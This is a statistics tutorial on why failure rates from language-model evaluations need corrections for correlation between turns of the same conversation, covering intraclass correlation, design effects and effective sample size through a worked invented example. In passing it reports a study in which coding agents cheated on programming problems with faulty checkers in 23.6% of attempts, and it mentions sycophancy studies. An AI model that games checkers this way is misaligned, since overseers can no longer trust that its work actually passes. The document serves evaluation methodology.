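# Why turns within a conversation are not independent observations in language-model failure statistics

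## Turns, conversations and what a failure rate counts

Language models sometimes produce replies that count as failures, such as recommending a dangerous drug dose or inventing a court case. Testers estimate how often this happens by running many conversations with a model, scoring each reply as acceptable or failed, and dividing the number of failures by the number of replies. They usually report this failure rate with a margin of error, which is commonly computed as if every reply were independent of the others. But replies within one conversation tend to resemble one another, so a thousand replies from forty conversations carry less information than a thousand replies from a thousand conversations, and the computed margin of error is usually too small.

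A *turn* is one reply by the model in a conversation. For an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line), a turn is one step, meaning a single action or tool call. A turn is the smallest unit a tester scores. A *conversation* is one complete exchange from a fresh start, or one complete run of an agent. A *scenario* is the prompt, persona or task from which the tester starts one or more conversations.

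A turn is scored as 1, a failure, if it broke the tester's rule and 0 if it did not. What the rule counts as a failure can be a matter of judgement. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) tested eight models on 500 fixed three-turn scenarios. In each, a seriously ill user announces a plan to treat the illness without a doctor and asks for medication guidance. An automated judge sorted every reply into safe, unsafe or "leaky", meaning that it disclosed relevant drug information without quite recommending anything. Whether a leaky reply is a failure is open to argument, and Jamil and Schmitt ran their main analyses both ways. The judge agreed with the physicians' final labels 94.3% of the time, so some of its verdicts are wrong, and correcting for dependence between turns will not fix those errors.

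The methods for handling dependence are easiest to compare on the same data. In an invented example, a tester runs 40 conversations of 25 turns each and scores all 1,000 turns, of which 50 fail.

| Failed turns in a conversation | Number of conversations | Failed turns in total |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 26 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 |
| **All** | **40** | **50** |

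### Two failure rates

The *per-turn failure rate* is failed turns divided by all turns, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The *per-conversation failure rate* is the share of conversations with at least one failed turn, here 14 out of 40, or 35%. Both describe the same test correctly, so a report that gives "the failure rate" without defining it is hard to use.

The per-turn rate is useful for estimating the number of bad replies. A company that expects its model to send ten million replies a month, in conversations like the tested ones, should expect about 500,000 bad ones and can plan its human review or message filtering accordingly. The per-conversation rate is useful for estimating how many users will meet a failure at all, or how often an agent can finish a 25-step task without a wrong step. This matters when a single wrong step, such as deleting the wrong database, can ruin the whole task.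 In Jamil and Schmitt's medical data, the model gave unsafe guidance at the second turn in 2,521 conversations and went back to a safe reply at the third in 495 of them. Jamil and Schmitt still counted all 2,521 as failed conversations, because the user already had the guidance.

Comparisons between models can also depend on which rate a tester picks. Jamil and Schmitt ranked their eight models by how often the first reply was unsafe, and again by how often a conversation that began safely turned unsafe later. Four of the 28 pairs of models swapped order between the two rankings.

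Neither rate can be calculated from the other without knowing how the failures are distributed across conversations. With the same 50 failures, and so the same 5% per-turn rate, the invented test could have had a per-conversation rate as low as 5%, if two conversations failed at every turn, or as high as 100%, if all 40 conversations had at least one failure. The per-conversation rate also depends on conversation length. The 35% is for 25-turn conversations, and longer ones would give the model more chances to fail.

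### Standard error, confidence interval and independence

The tester usually wants to know about more than these 1,000 turns. The observed 5% estimates a *true rate*, the failure rate over all the conversations of this kind that the tester might have run. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, makes a similar distinction for question-and-answer benchmarks, between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy across all similar questions. Estimating the second requires wider intervals, because the selection of questions adds random variation.

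Another 40 conversations would have given a somewhat different figure, perhaps 4.1% or 6.3%. The *standard error* is the typical size of that variation from one test to the next. The *95% confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured figure. The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. Averages of many independent scores closely follow this curve.

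The usual formula for the standard error of a rate is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the failure rate and *n* the number of scores. It takes three steps to derive, and independence enters at only one of them. A single turn scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance (the average squared distance from its mean) of *p*(1−*p*). Next, the variance of the total over *n* turns is *n* times as large, *np*(1−*p*), provided that the turns are independent. Dividing the total by *n* to get a rate divides the variance by *n*², which leaves *p*(1−*p*)/*n*, and the standard error is the square root of that.

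Two turns are *independent* if learning the result of one leaves the probability of failure in the other unchanged. If a failure in one makes a failure in the other more likely, the two scores have a positive covariance, and the variance of the total gains a term for every such pair:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n^2}\Big[\,n\,p(1-p) + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(s_i, s_j)\Big]$$

Here *p̂* is the observed rate and *s* is the score of a turn. In the invented test, each conversation contains 300 pairs of turns, for a total of 12,000 pairs across all conversations. The usual formula sets the covariance of each pair to zero, but with so many pairs, even small covariances can add up.

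With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 1,000, the formula gives a standard error of 0.69 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from about 3.6% to 6.4%. This is the *naive interval*, so called because it treats all 1,000 turns as independent. *On variation and uncertainty* defines a 95% confidence interval as one that includes the true value in 95% of all possible samples of the same size, provided that the assumptions behind the statistics are realistic. Statisticians call the percentage of samples in which the interval includes the true value its *coverage*. If the turns are positively correlated, the naive interval's coverage will be below 95%, perhaps far below, and readers can't tell this from the reported numbers.

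### Failures that bunch together

The table already contains a sign that the naive interval is wrong. If every turn failed independently with probability 5%, a 25-turn conversation would have no failures with probability 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. The other 72%, or about 29 of the 40 conversations, would contain at least one failure, but the tester found failures in only 14.

If turns were independent, the table would show, on average, about 11 conversations with no failure, 15 with exactly one, 9 with two and 5 with three or more. The test produced 26, 0, 5 and 9. With independent turns, the chance of 26 or more clean conversations out of 40 is roughly one in a million. The mismatch can't be explained by some positions in a conversation being riskier than others, such as those near the end. For a given average rate, independent turns with unequal risks produce failures in more conversations than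 turns with equal risks, so the expected share of conversations with a failure would rise above 72%.

This bunching makes the estimate less stable than the naive standard error implies. Three conversations account for 20 of the 50 failures. If the tester had not run the one with eight failures, the per-turn rate would have been 42 out of 975, or 4.3%. Leaving out that one conversation of the 40 lowers the estimate by 0.7 percentage points, about as much as the naive standard error for the entire test.

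Real results show the same pattern, though less cleanly. Jamil and Schmitt found unsafe replies in 26.4% of first turns, 63.0% of second turns and 53.1% of third turns. If turns were independent, those rates would put at least one unsafe reply in about 87% of conversations, but the observed share was 71.6%. Complete overlap would have given 63.0%, the second-turn rate, so the result is closer to complete overlap than to independence. These figures pool eight models, some of which fail far more often than others. Those differences must explain part of the gap between 87% and 71.6%, and the pooled figures alone cannot show how much dependence between turns remains among a single model's conversations.

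Turns in the same conversation resemble one another for two reasons. They share a scenario and a user, so a request that can lead the model to a bad answer at turn 3 is often still in effect at turn 10. The model also generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. For this reason, Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, regards the dependence as inherent to conversation rather than specific to particular data.

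### The unit that the tester sampled

Biologists call this problem *pseudoreplication*, a term that the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert defined in the 1980s. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) describes it as confusing the number of data points with the number of independent samples. Measuring one person ten times gives only one piece of information about the average height of a population, whereas measuring ten unrelated people gives ten. Lazic gives the example of two rats, each measured ten times, from a population whose true mean is 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent produces a 95% interval from 32.9 to 40.2, which looks precise but excludes the true mean. Averaging each rat's measurements first, and so working with two numbers, produces an interval from −46.3 to 119.4. That interval is nearly useless, but two rats really do provide very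 little information about a population. Measuring the same two rats more often would narrow the first interval further but barely change the second.

*Violating the normality assumption may be the lesser of two evils* gives an example closer to a failure rate, since it concerns a proportion. A butterfly lands on one plant species and lays 50 eggs, then lands on another and lays 50 more. Treating each egg as an observation gives a 50% preference for the first plant, with an interval from about 40% to 60%. But the butterfly made only two choices, and treating each landing as an observation gives the same 50% with an interval from about 1% to 99%. Forty conversations provide much more information than two landings. Turns are also less alike than eggs in a clutch, so for estimating the per-turn rate, the invented test is equivalent to more than 40 independent observations, though far fewer than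 1,000.

The mistake is common even where textbooks warn against it. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed animal experiments that treated parents and measured their offspring, and found pseudoreplication in 46% of them. For conversations with language models, Schessl looked at about 30 papers that report turn-level statistics and counted 26 that make no correction for dependence. That is one researcher's survey of a modest sample, but the result is lopsided. The error is also hard to notice because it doesn't change the estimate. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), where one measurement had 195 rows of data from 75 distinct prompts, the statistics appendix notes that an unchanged estimate with a narrowed interval "is hard to catch by inspection". In the invented test, 5%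 is still the right estimate of the per-turn rate, but the interval of 3.6% to 6.4% is suspect.

The standard reference on statistics for language-model evaluations is Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (November 2024), which covers standard errors, comparisons between models and the number of questions a test needs. One of its five recommendations is to use standard errors that allow for correlation within groups when a benchmark's questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. On one benchmark, these standard errors were about three times as large as the naive ones. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of the paper, gives the rule as clustering "on the unit of randomization", where a *cluster* is a group of observations that may resemble one another. In a reading test that unit is the passage,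 because the test's creators sampled passages and each passage came with its own questions.

Applied to conversations, the rule is to cluster by whatever the tester drew independently. Often that is the conversation, and Schessl's advice is to "always cluster by conversation". When several conversations start from the same scenario, clustering by scenario is safer. Jamil and Schmitt ran each scenario on all eight models and computed their intervals by resampling whole scenarios, including every model's conversation and all its turns.

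In the invented test, the tester drew 40 conversations. If these are independent of one another, the ordinary formula applies to the per-conversation rate with *n* = 40, and the 35% has an interval from about 20% to 50%. The precision of the per-turn rate is harder to work out. It lies somewhere between that of 40 observations and that of 1,000, depending on how alike the turns within a conversation are.

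## Intraclass correlation: how alike the turns of one conversation are

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the correlation between the scores of two turns drawn at random from the same conversation:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s_1, s_2)}{p(1-p)}$$

The numerator is the average covariance between two turns of the same conversation, which the usual standard-error formula sets to zero. The denominator is the variance of a single turn. With scores of 0 and 1, the covariance is the probability that both turns in a pair fail, minus *p*². In the invented test, both turns fail in 88 of the 12,000 pairs, whereas independent turns would produce about 30. The covariance is 88/12,000 − 0.0025, or 0.0048, and dividing it by the variance, 0.0475, gives a correlation of about 0.10.

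Even a correlation of 0.10 matters when failures are rare. If one turn in a conversation has failed, the chance that another turn in it also fails is *p* + *ρ*(1−*p*). With an overall failure rate *p* of 5% and a correlation *ρ* of 0.10, this is about 15%, nearly three times the overall rate.

### The ICC as a share of variance

Statisticians also define the ICC as the share of the total variance that lies between conversations. To see why the two definitions agree, suppose that each conversation has its own failure probability *π*, which depends on things like the scenario and the user, and that its turns fail independently at that rate. Across conversations, *π* has mean *p* and variance σ²_b. Two turns from one conversation both fail with probability *π*², which averages *p*² + σ²_b. Subtracting *p*² leaves a covariance of exactly σ²_b. The variance of a single turn splits into two parts,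 the variance between conversations and the average variance within them (σ²_w), so that

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

The definitions differ only below zero, because a correlation can be negative and a share of variance cannot.

An ICC of 1 means that every conversation fails at all of its turns or at none. In the invented test, two conversations would have 25 failures each and the other 38 would have none, so scoring more than one turn per conversation would add no information. An ICC of 0 means that a failure at one turn gives no information, on average, about the other turns. Failures would then be spread across conversations much as they are with independent turns, and about 11 of the 40 conversations would have none.

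A negative ICC means that failures are spread across conversations more evenly than chance would spread them. An agent that fails at the same difficult step in every run, and nowhere else, produces this pattern. So might a user who complains after the first bad reply and makes the model more careful. If 30 of the 40 conversations had one failure and the other 10 had two, the per-turn rate would still be 5%, but the ICC would be about −0.035. With 25 turns per conversation, the ICC can't be lower than −1/24, or about −0.042, because the variance of the number of failures in a conversation would then be negative.

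### Estimating the ICC from 40 conversations

The usual estimate comes from *analysis of variance*, which compares the variation between conversations with the variation within them.

| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Between conversations | 6.54 | 39 | 0.1677 |
| Within conversations | 40.96 | 960 | 0.0427 |

For the top row, each conversation contributes the squared difference between its failure rate and the overall 5%, multiplied by 25, the number of turns. The conversation with eight failures has a rate of 32%, so it contributes 0.27² × 25, or 1.82, which is more than the 26 clean conversations combined. The 40 contributions add up to 6.54, and dividing by 39 (one less than the number of conversations) gives the *between-conversation mean square*.

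The bottom row uses the squared difference between each turn's score and the failure rate of its own conversation. These squares add up to 40.96. Each of the 40 conversations has 24 degrees of freedom, one less than its number of turns, so the divisor is 40 × 24 = 960.

If the turns were independent, the two mean squares would estimate the same variance and come out roughly equal. Here the between-conversation figure is 3.9 times as large. The excess, spread over 25 turns, estimates the variance between conversations:

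$$\hat\sigma_b^2 = \frac{0.1677 - 0.0427}{25} = 0.0050 \qquad\qquad \hat\rho = \frac{0.0050}{0.0050 + 0.0427} \approx 0.105$$

Counting pairs gave almost the same result. A variance of 0.0050 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, which is large compared with a mean of 5%. Most conversations of this kind must therefore have a failure probability near zero, and a few must have a much higher one.

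Even if every conversation had the same true failure probability, the observed rates would differ because each comes from only 25 turns. Without subtracting this noise, the variance of the 40 observed rates would give an ICC of 0.136.

Forty conversations give only an imprecise estimate of the ICC. The textbook 95% interval, which uses the ratio of the two mean squares and assumes normally distributed data, runs from 0.06 to 0.18. Scores of 0 and 1 are far from normal, so that interval is only a guide. A large-sample standard error that avoids this assumption, based on how much each conversation moves the estimate, is about 0.028, which gives an interval from 0.05 to 0.16. Both intervals exclude zero, but the upper end of each is about three times the lower. The estimate also depends heavily on the conversations with the most failures. It drops to 0.082 when the conversation with eight failures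 is removed, and to 0.061 when the one with seven is removed as well.

### The same turns can have several ICCs

Both variances in the ICC formula depend on how the tester set up the measurement, so a model with an ICC of 0.1 in one test may have a different ICC in another. A mixture of harmless and adversarial scenarios increases the variance between conversations, while 40 conversations from one scenario may show hardly any. A judge that makes random errors adds variance within conversations and so lowers the ICC.

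How alike the turns are also depends on what the tester scores. Schessl computed 66 metrics on the same 202 conversations. The correlation between one turn and the next (the lag-1 autocorrelation, which is related to the ICC) ranged from 0.057 for a measure of how far the text moves at each turn to 0.928 for running totals, each of which includes the turns before it.

The ICC can change with the cutoff between pass and fail, even when the text and the judge stay the same. Noonan (2026) demonstrated this in *The Exceedance Design Effect* with 14,041 sentences from 946 news documents, each scored for how badly a name-recognition model's output fitted the correct labels. He drew samples of about 1,000 sentences, 4,000 times by picking sentences individually and 4,000 times by taking whole documents. From each sample he set a cutoff meant to leave a chosen share of sentences below it, then checked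 what share of the full collection fell below it. The more this share varied from sample to sample, the less information the samples contained.

Sentences picked individually were worth about 1,000 independent observations at every cutoff, as they should be. For whole documents, the answer depended on the cutoff:

| Share of sentences below the cutoff | ICC after the cut | Independent sentences with the same precision |
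|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.135 | 217 |
| 80% | 0.083 | 326 |
| 90% | 0.037 | 485 |
| 95% | 0.027 | 621 |

So the same 1,000 or so rows gave as much information as 217 independent rows for a question about the median, and as much as 621 for a question about the worst 5%. The ICC in the table is the correlation between two sentences in whether they fall above or below the cutoff, which can differ from the correlation between their scores.

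An artificial example from the same paper shows the difference. It uses pairs of scores between 0 and 1. In half of the pairs the two scores are identical, and in the other half they add up to 1, such as 0.95 and 0.05. The positive and negative correlations cancel, so the scores are uncorrelated overall. If a score above 0.9 counts as a failure, both scores fail in 10% of the identical pairs and in none of the others. That is 5% of all pairs, compared with 1% if the scores were independent, and the correlation between the failures is 0.44.

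Noonan found a milder case in real data, using the 11,873 questions of the reading benchmark SQuAD 2.0, grouped by paragraph. Each question's score measured how strongly a model preferred "no answer" to its best answer. The ICC was −0.003 for the raw scores and 0.064 after a cut at the 90th percentile.

Testers of language models often make such cuts. Suppose a judge rates each reply from 1 to 10 for harmfulness, and the tester counts 8 and above as a failure. The ICC that matters for the failure rate is the ICC of the resulting zeros and ones. If the tester later lowers the cutoff to 5, they need to re-estimate the ICC and every margin of error that depends on it. The same is true of verbal categories. Jamil and Schmitt in effect used two cutoffs when they ran their medical analyses with and without "leaky" replies as failures, and turns may not be equally alike under both.

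Severe failures do not necessarily cluster less than mild ones. The ICC falls towards the extremes in Noonan's documents and in a standard bell-curve model, where a correlation of 0.6 between scores becomes 0.32 for the worst 10% and 0.18 for the worst 1%. But if severe failures occur only after a user has broken through a model's safeguards, they may cluster more than minor slips. A rare failure can also be hard to measure even when its ICC is low, because the error can still be large relative to a small rate.

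The ICC can also depend on how it is estimated. At the 95% cutoff, analysis of variance gave an ICC of 0.050 for Noonan. This is nearly twice the 0.027 in the table, which was calculated from the spread of the counts per document. The documents ranged from 3 to 197 sentences, and the two methods weight long and short documents differently. The count-based figure came closer to the measured precision. In the invented test, where every conversation has 25 turns, both methods give 0.105.

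### When a high ICC is good news

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, use the ICC to measure how reliable agents are. They group repeated attempts by question, so a high ICC means that an agent tends to get the same result each time it tries a question, which is what a user wants. For a tester estimating a failure rate, a high ICC within conversations is a problem because each additional turn adds little information.

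The team ran agents 64 times per question on all 165 questions in the validation set of GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that need reasoning and tools, and on 50 of the 824 questions in FRAMES, a benchmark of retrieval from several documents. Another model judged the answers, and an attempt that ran out of time counted as wrong. On GAIA, the ICC ranged from 0.304 to 0.774:

| GAIA level | GPT-4o: accuracy | GPT-4o: ICC | GPT-5: accuracy | GPT-5: ICC |
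|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (53 questions) | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| 2 (86 questions) | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| 3 (26 questions) | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |

On FRAMES the order reversed. GPT-5 with web search was more accurate than GPT-4o with web search (77% against 64%) but had a lower ICC (0.496 against 0.735). Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting the ICC beside accuracy and trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC also improves.

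That rule deserves some caution because the ICC is a ratio, which can be low either because attempts at the same question vary a lot or because the questions differ little from one another. On the hardest level, the published figures imply a variance within questions of about 0.044 for GPT-4o and 0.094 for GPT-5, so two attempts at the same question would disagree about 9% of the time for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-5. By that measure GPT-4o was more consistent, since it nearly always failed. The paper treats GPT-4o's ICC of 0.304 as a sign of erratic behaviour, but it was low because the questions hardly differed in how often GPT-4o solved them. The variance within questions, which the paper also recommends reporting, is a better guide to consistency.

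These estimates are too high when there are few attempts per question, because the paper's formula uses the raw variance of the question averages without the subtraction described above. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, the estimate fell from 0.428 with 2 attempts per question to 0.304 with 64.

In the same results, a high ICC widens the confidence interval. GPT-4o made 3,392 attempts at the 53 easiest questions. Treating those attempts as independent would put the margin of error on its accuracy at about ±1.4 percentage points, but the paper's interval is ±8.7 points, because 53 questions are a small sample no matter how many times an agent repeats them.

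### Pooling models or tasks

Suppose a tester runs equal numbers of conversations with two models, one that fails at 1% of turns and another that fails at 9%, and that each model's turns are independent. Each model's ICC is then zero. If the tester pools the conversations, the average failure rate is 5% and the variance between conversations is 0.04², or 0.0016. Dividing by the total variance, 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, gives an ICC of 0.034. This correlation comes entirely from the difference between the models, so an analysis of either model alone would not need to correct for it.

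Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, studied coding agents on four scientific tasks. They varied the agent's instructions, time limit, underlying model and other settings, for 432 configurations per task, and ran each configuration five times. Their groups were configurations, so the ICC was the share of variance in scores that came from differences between configurations. It was 0.29, 0.33, 0.46 and 0.48 for the four tasks. Some tasks are easier than others, so pooling the raw scores would have counted differences between tasks as differences between configurations and pushed the pooled ICC above all four values. They therefore subtracted each task's average before pooling three of the tasks, which gave an ICC of 0.39.

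The same remedy works for failure rates. A tester can estimate the ICC separately for each model, or subtract each model's own failure rate first. Whether to do the same for scenarios depends on how the tester chose them. If they are a random sample from a larger set, the tester should not subtract the differences between them, because those differences belong in the margin of error, as with NIST's benchmark questions.

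### Published values

There seem to be few published figures for the ICC of failures among the turns of one model's conversations, which is the quantity the invented test needs. Most available values come from data grouped in some other way.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to a user's pressure, and reports an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.46 for its answer-level outcome, grouped by test item. *AMEL* (2026) measures how earlier messages bias a model's judgements and reports an ICC of only 0.066 by item and 0.026 by model. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.36 for hallucinations grouped by model, although six models are too few for a precise estimate.

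Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested whether coding agents cheat when a programming problem has a faulty checker. Eight models each attempted nine such problems five times, giving 40 attempts per problem. The agents cheated in 23.6% of attempts overall, but the rate on individual problems ranged from 2.5% to 77.5%. That range alone implies an ICC of at least 0.2 among attempts at the same problem.

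| Study | What the score records | Groups | ICC |
|---|---|---|---:|
| *AMEL* | Bias in judgements | Models | 0.026 |
| *AMEL* | Bias in judgements | Items | 0.066 |
| Gomez | Cheating on coding problems | Problems | at least 0.2 |
| Wiedmann and colleagues | Score on scientific tasks | Agent configurations | 0.29–0.48 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | Correct answers | Questions | 0.30–0.77 |
| *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* | Hallucination | Models | 0.36 (log-odds) |
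| *Talked Out of the Truth* | Sycophancy | Items | 0.46 (log-odds) |

The two values marked "log-odds" are on a transformed scale that statisticians often use to model failures. For rare failures they are usually larger than the ICC of the zeros and ones, so they can't replace it. None of the rows groups turns by conversation, and the range from 0.03 to 0.77 is too wide to justify a default value.

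*Lost in Delusion* (2026) scores the safety of single turns in conversations with deluded or distressed users, and its statistical models include separate terms for the conversation and the user's persona. Anyone who fits such a model can calculate an ICC from it in one line. In a much larger study, *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 replies and the user messages that followed them, from 98,007 real conversations. They found that users question and dispute answers more often in some conversations than in others. But this is a finding about users, and a model's errors could cluster more or less than the complaints about them.

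The scarcity fits Schessl's finding that most papers with turn-level statistics don't correct for dependence, since a researcher who doesn't correct for it has no reason to calculate an ICC. For now, testers have to estimate the ICC from their own conversations. They can do this without further testing, because the estimate needs only the number of turns and failures in each conversation.

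## Design effect and effective sample size: how false precision arises

Even an ICC of 0.105 can greatly reduce precision, because it applies to every pair of turns in a conversation. The *design effect* measures this loss as the true variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if all turns were independent.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose a tester runs *k* conversations of *m* turns each. Each turn's score has variance *p*(1−*p*), and any two turns in the same conversation have covariance *ρp*(1−*p*). Turns from different conversations are independent.

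Let *T* be the number of failures in one conversation. Its variance is the sum of *m* single-turn variances and *m*(*m*−1) covariances, since each pair of turns counts twice:

$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = m\,p(1-p) + m(m-1)\,\rho\,p(1-p)$$

Both terms contain *mp*(1−*p*), and taking it out gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = m\,p(1-p)\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big]$$

The conversations are independent, so the variance of the total number of failures is *k* times as large. The failure rate is that total divided by *km*, which divides the variance by (*km*)²:

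$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{km}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big]$$

The fraction is the naive variance for *km* independent turns, and the bracket is the design effect, *D*. In the invented test, *D* is 1 + 24 × 0.105, about 3.5. In units of one turn's variance, the 25 turns of a conversation contribute 25 to the variance of *T*, and the covariances between them contribute another 63.

The survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced the term "design effect" and its formula in his textbook *Survey Sampling* (1965). His clusters were groups of people, such as the residents of one neighbourhood. The formula assumes that all clusters are the same size and that any two members of a cluster are equally correlated. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri start from the same model in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*. For conversations, equal correlation means that turns 3 and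 4 are assumed to be no more alike than turns 3 and 24.

When a finished test has conversations of equal length, the design effect formula needs only the average correlation between turns in the same conversation, even if some pairs are more correlated than others. Kish et al. (1975), in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*, derive the same expression with *ρ* as the average over all such pairs. The assumption of equal correlation matters when a tester applies an ICC from 25-turn conversations to 100-turn conversations. Unequal lengths need a separate correction, which usually makes the design effect larger.

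### What 1,000 turns are worth

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent turns that would give the same precision, calculated by dividing the number of turns by the design effect. The 1,000 turns of the invented test give about as much precision as 284 independent turns. The standard error is the naive one multiplied by the square root of the design effect, which is nearly 1.9 here, so it rises from 0.69 to 1.29 percentage points. The 95% interval widens from 3.6% to 6.4% under the naive calculation to 2.5% to 7.5%.

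The standard error should be multiplied by the square root of the design effect, but it is easy to forget the square root. *GEMCo* (2026), a paper on substitute data for confidential counselling conversations, multiplies by the design effect itself in an appendix. In the invented test, that would produce an interval from 0.2% to 9.8%, as wide as if the tester had scored only about 81 independent turns.

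Losses of this size occur in real evaluations. *Who Gets Named* (2026) examines when language models that cite sources mention individual people by name. Its dataset has 2,400 responses, an average of 20 per prompt, with an ICC of 0.258 within prompts. The design effect is 5.9, so the effective sample size is 407.

Readers can calculate the effective sample size only if a report gives them enough information. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which describes a test with 328 harmful prompts and five sampled responses to each. The card reports four prompts where the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal, but not how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. The effective number of responses could be anywhere from 328, if the five responses to a prompt always agreed, to 1,640, if they were independent.

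### How often the naive interval misses

Since the true standard error is √*D* times the naive one, the naive interval extends only 1.96/√*D* true standard errors on either side of the estimate. If the estimate follows a bell curve, the coverage is

$$\text{coverage} \approx 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{D}}\right) - 1$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of the bell curve that lies below *x*. In the invented test, the naive interval extends 1.04 true standard errors, which gives a coverage of about 70%. An interval labelled 95% would therefore miss the true rate in 30% of tests, six times as often as it should.

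Running more conversations does not fix the naive interval's coverage, because the design effect does not depend on the number of conversations, *k*. With 4,000 conversations instead of 40, the interval would be a tenth as wide but would still miss the true failure rate 30% of the time.

The coverage depends on the ICC and on the length of the conversations:

| ICC | 5 turns | 25 turns | 100 turns |
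|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 95% | 92% | 84% |
| 0.05 | 93% | 81% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 71% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 58% | 33% |

An ICC of 0.01 has little effect in five-turn conversations, but at 100 turns it doubles the variance. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* makes the same point about medical trials. At an ICC of 0.01, the standard error must be multiplied by 1.04 for clusters of 10, by 1.41 for clusters of 100 and by 3.31 for clusters of 1,000. For an agent that takes 1,000 steps in each run, a naive 95% interval would therefore cover the true value only about 45% of the time. Whether an ICC is negligible depends on the length of the conversations. An ICC of 1/(*m*−1) is a convenient warning sign, because at that value the variance has doubled and coverage has fallen to 83%.

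The coverage formula agrees closely with a simulation in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026). The simulated classifier labeled texts correctly 90% of the time on average, but more often for some writers than for others. Anglin drew each writer's accuracy from a smooth distribution with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which gives an ICC of about 0.11. She then drew samples of 5 to 50 writers, with about 30 texts each, and computed intervals as if the texts were independent. These intervals contained the true accuracy about 65% of the time, compared with the 66% the formula predicts.

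### The limit on what longer conversations can add

Longer conversations provide more turns, but they also raise the design effect. Rearranging the variance formula shows the balance between the two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{k}\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right]$$

As *m* grows, the second term in the bracket shrinks towards zero and the first stays the same, so the variance approaches *ρp*(1−*p*)/*k* and the effective sample size approaches *k*/*ρ*. For the invented test, that limit is about 381 independent turns, however long the 40 conversations become.

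| Conversations | Turns in each | Total turns | Effective turns | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 40 | ±6.8 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 141 | ±3.6 |
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 284 | ±2.5 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 351 | ±2.3 |
| 40 | no limit | no limit | 381 | ±2.2 |
| 80 | 25 | 2,000 | 569 | ±1.8 |

Scoring 3,000 more turns in the same 40 conversations would reduce the margin of error by about a quarter of a percentage point. Scoring another 40 conversations of 25 turns each would add only 1,000 turns but reduce it by almost three times as much.

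The limit exists because *ρp*(1−*p*) is the variance between conversations, which adding turns does not reduce. With endless turns, the tester would learn the exact failure probability of each of the 40 conversations, but would still have a sample of only 40 from all possible conversations. *Who Gets Named* was already close to its own limit. Its 20 responses to each of 120 prompts gave an effective sample size of 407, and more responses per prompt could never have raised that above about 465.

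Anglin gives a similar comparison with the number of labelled texts fixed at 400, an ICC of 0.1 and an accuracy of 90%. The margin of error is ±4.3 percentage points with 10 texts from each of 40 writers, and ±9.3 points with 50 texts from each of eight writers.

These calculations assume that the average correlation between turns does not change as conversations get longer. If distant turns are less correlated than neighbouring ones, the average falls with length, and extra turns add more to the effective sample size than the table shows.

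### Identical turns, zero correlation and negative correlation

At an ICC of 1, all turns of a conversation have the same result, and the design effect equals the number of turns per conversation. The effective sample size of the 1,000 turns would then be 40, the number of conversations. Schessl uses this number as a lower limit on the effective sample size in his correction for dependence.

This extreme case also allows an exact check on the coverage formula. With a true rate of 5%, the naive interval contains 5% only if exactly two of the 40 conversations fail. One failed conversation puts the interval entirely below 5%, and three put it entirely above. The chance that exactly two fail is 28%, and the formula gives 30%.

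When the ICC is zero, the design effect is 1 and the naive interval is right. This can happen even if the turns are not fully independent. If positive and negative correlations between pairs of turns average out to zero, the variance of the failure rate is the same as with independent turns.

A negative ICC makes the naive interval too wide. In the earlier example where 30 conversations had one failure and 10 had two, the ICC was about −0.035. A model that corrects itself after a failure and is then less likely to fail again could produce such data. The design effect is 0.16, so the 1,000 turns give as precise an estimate as more than 6,000 independent turns would. The correct interval is about 4.5% to 5.5%, and the naive interval is 2.5 times as wide.

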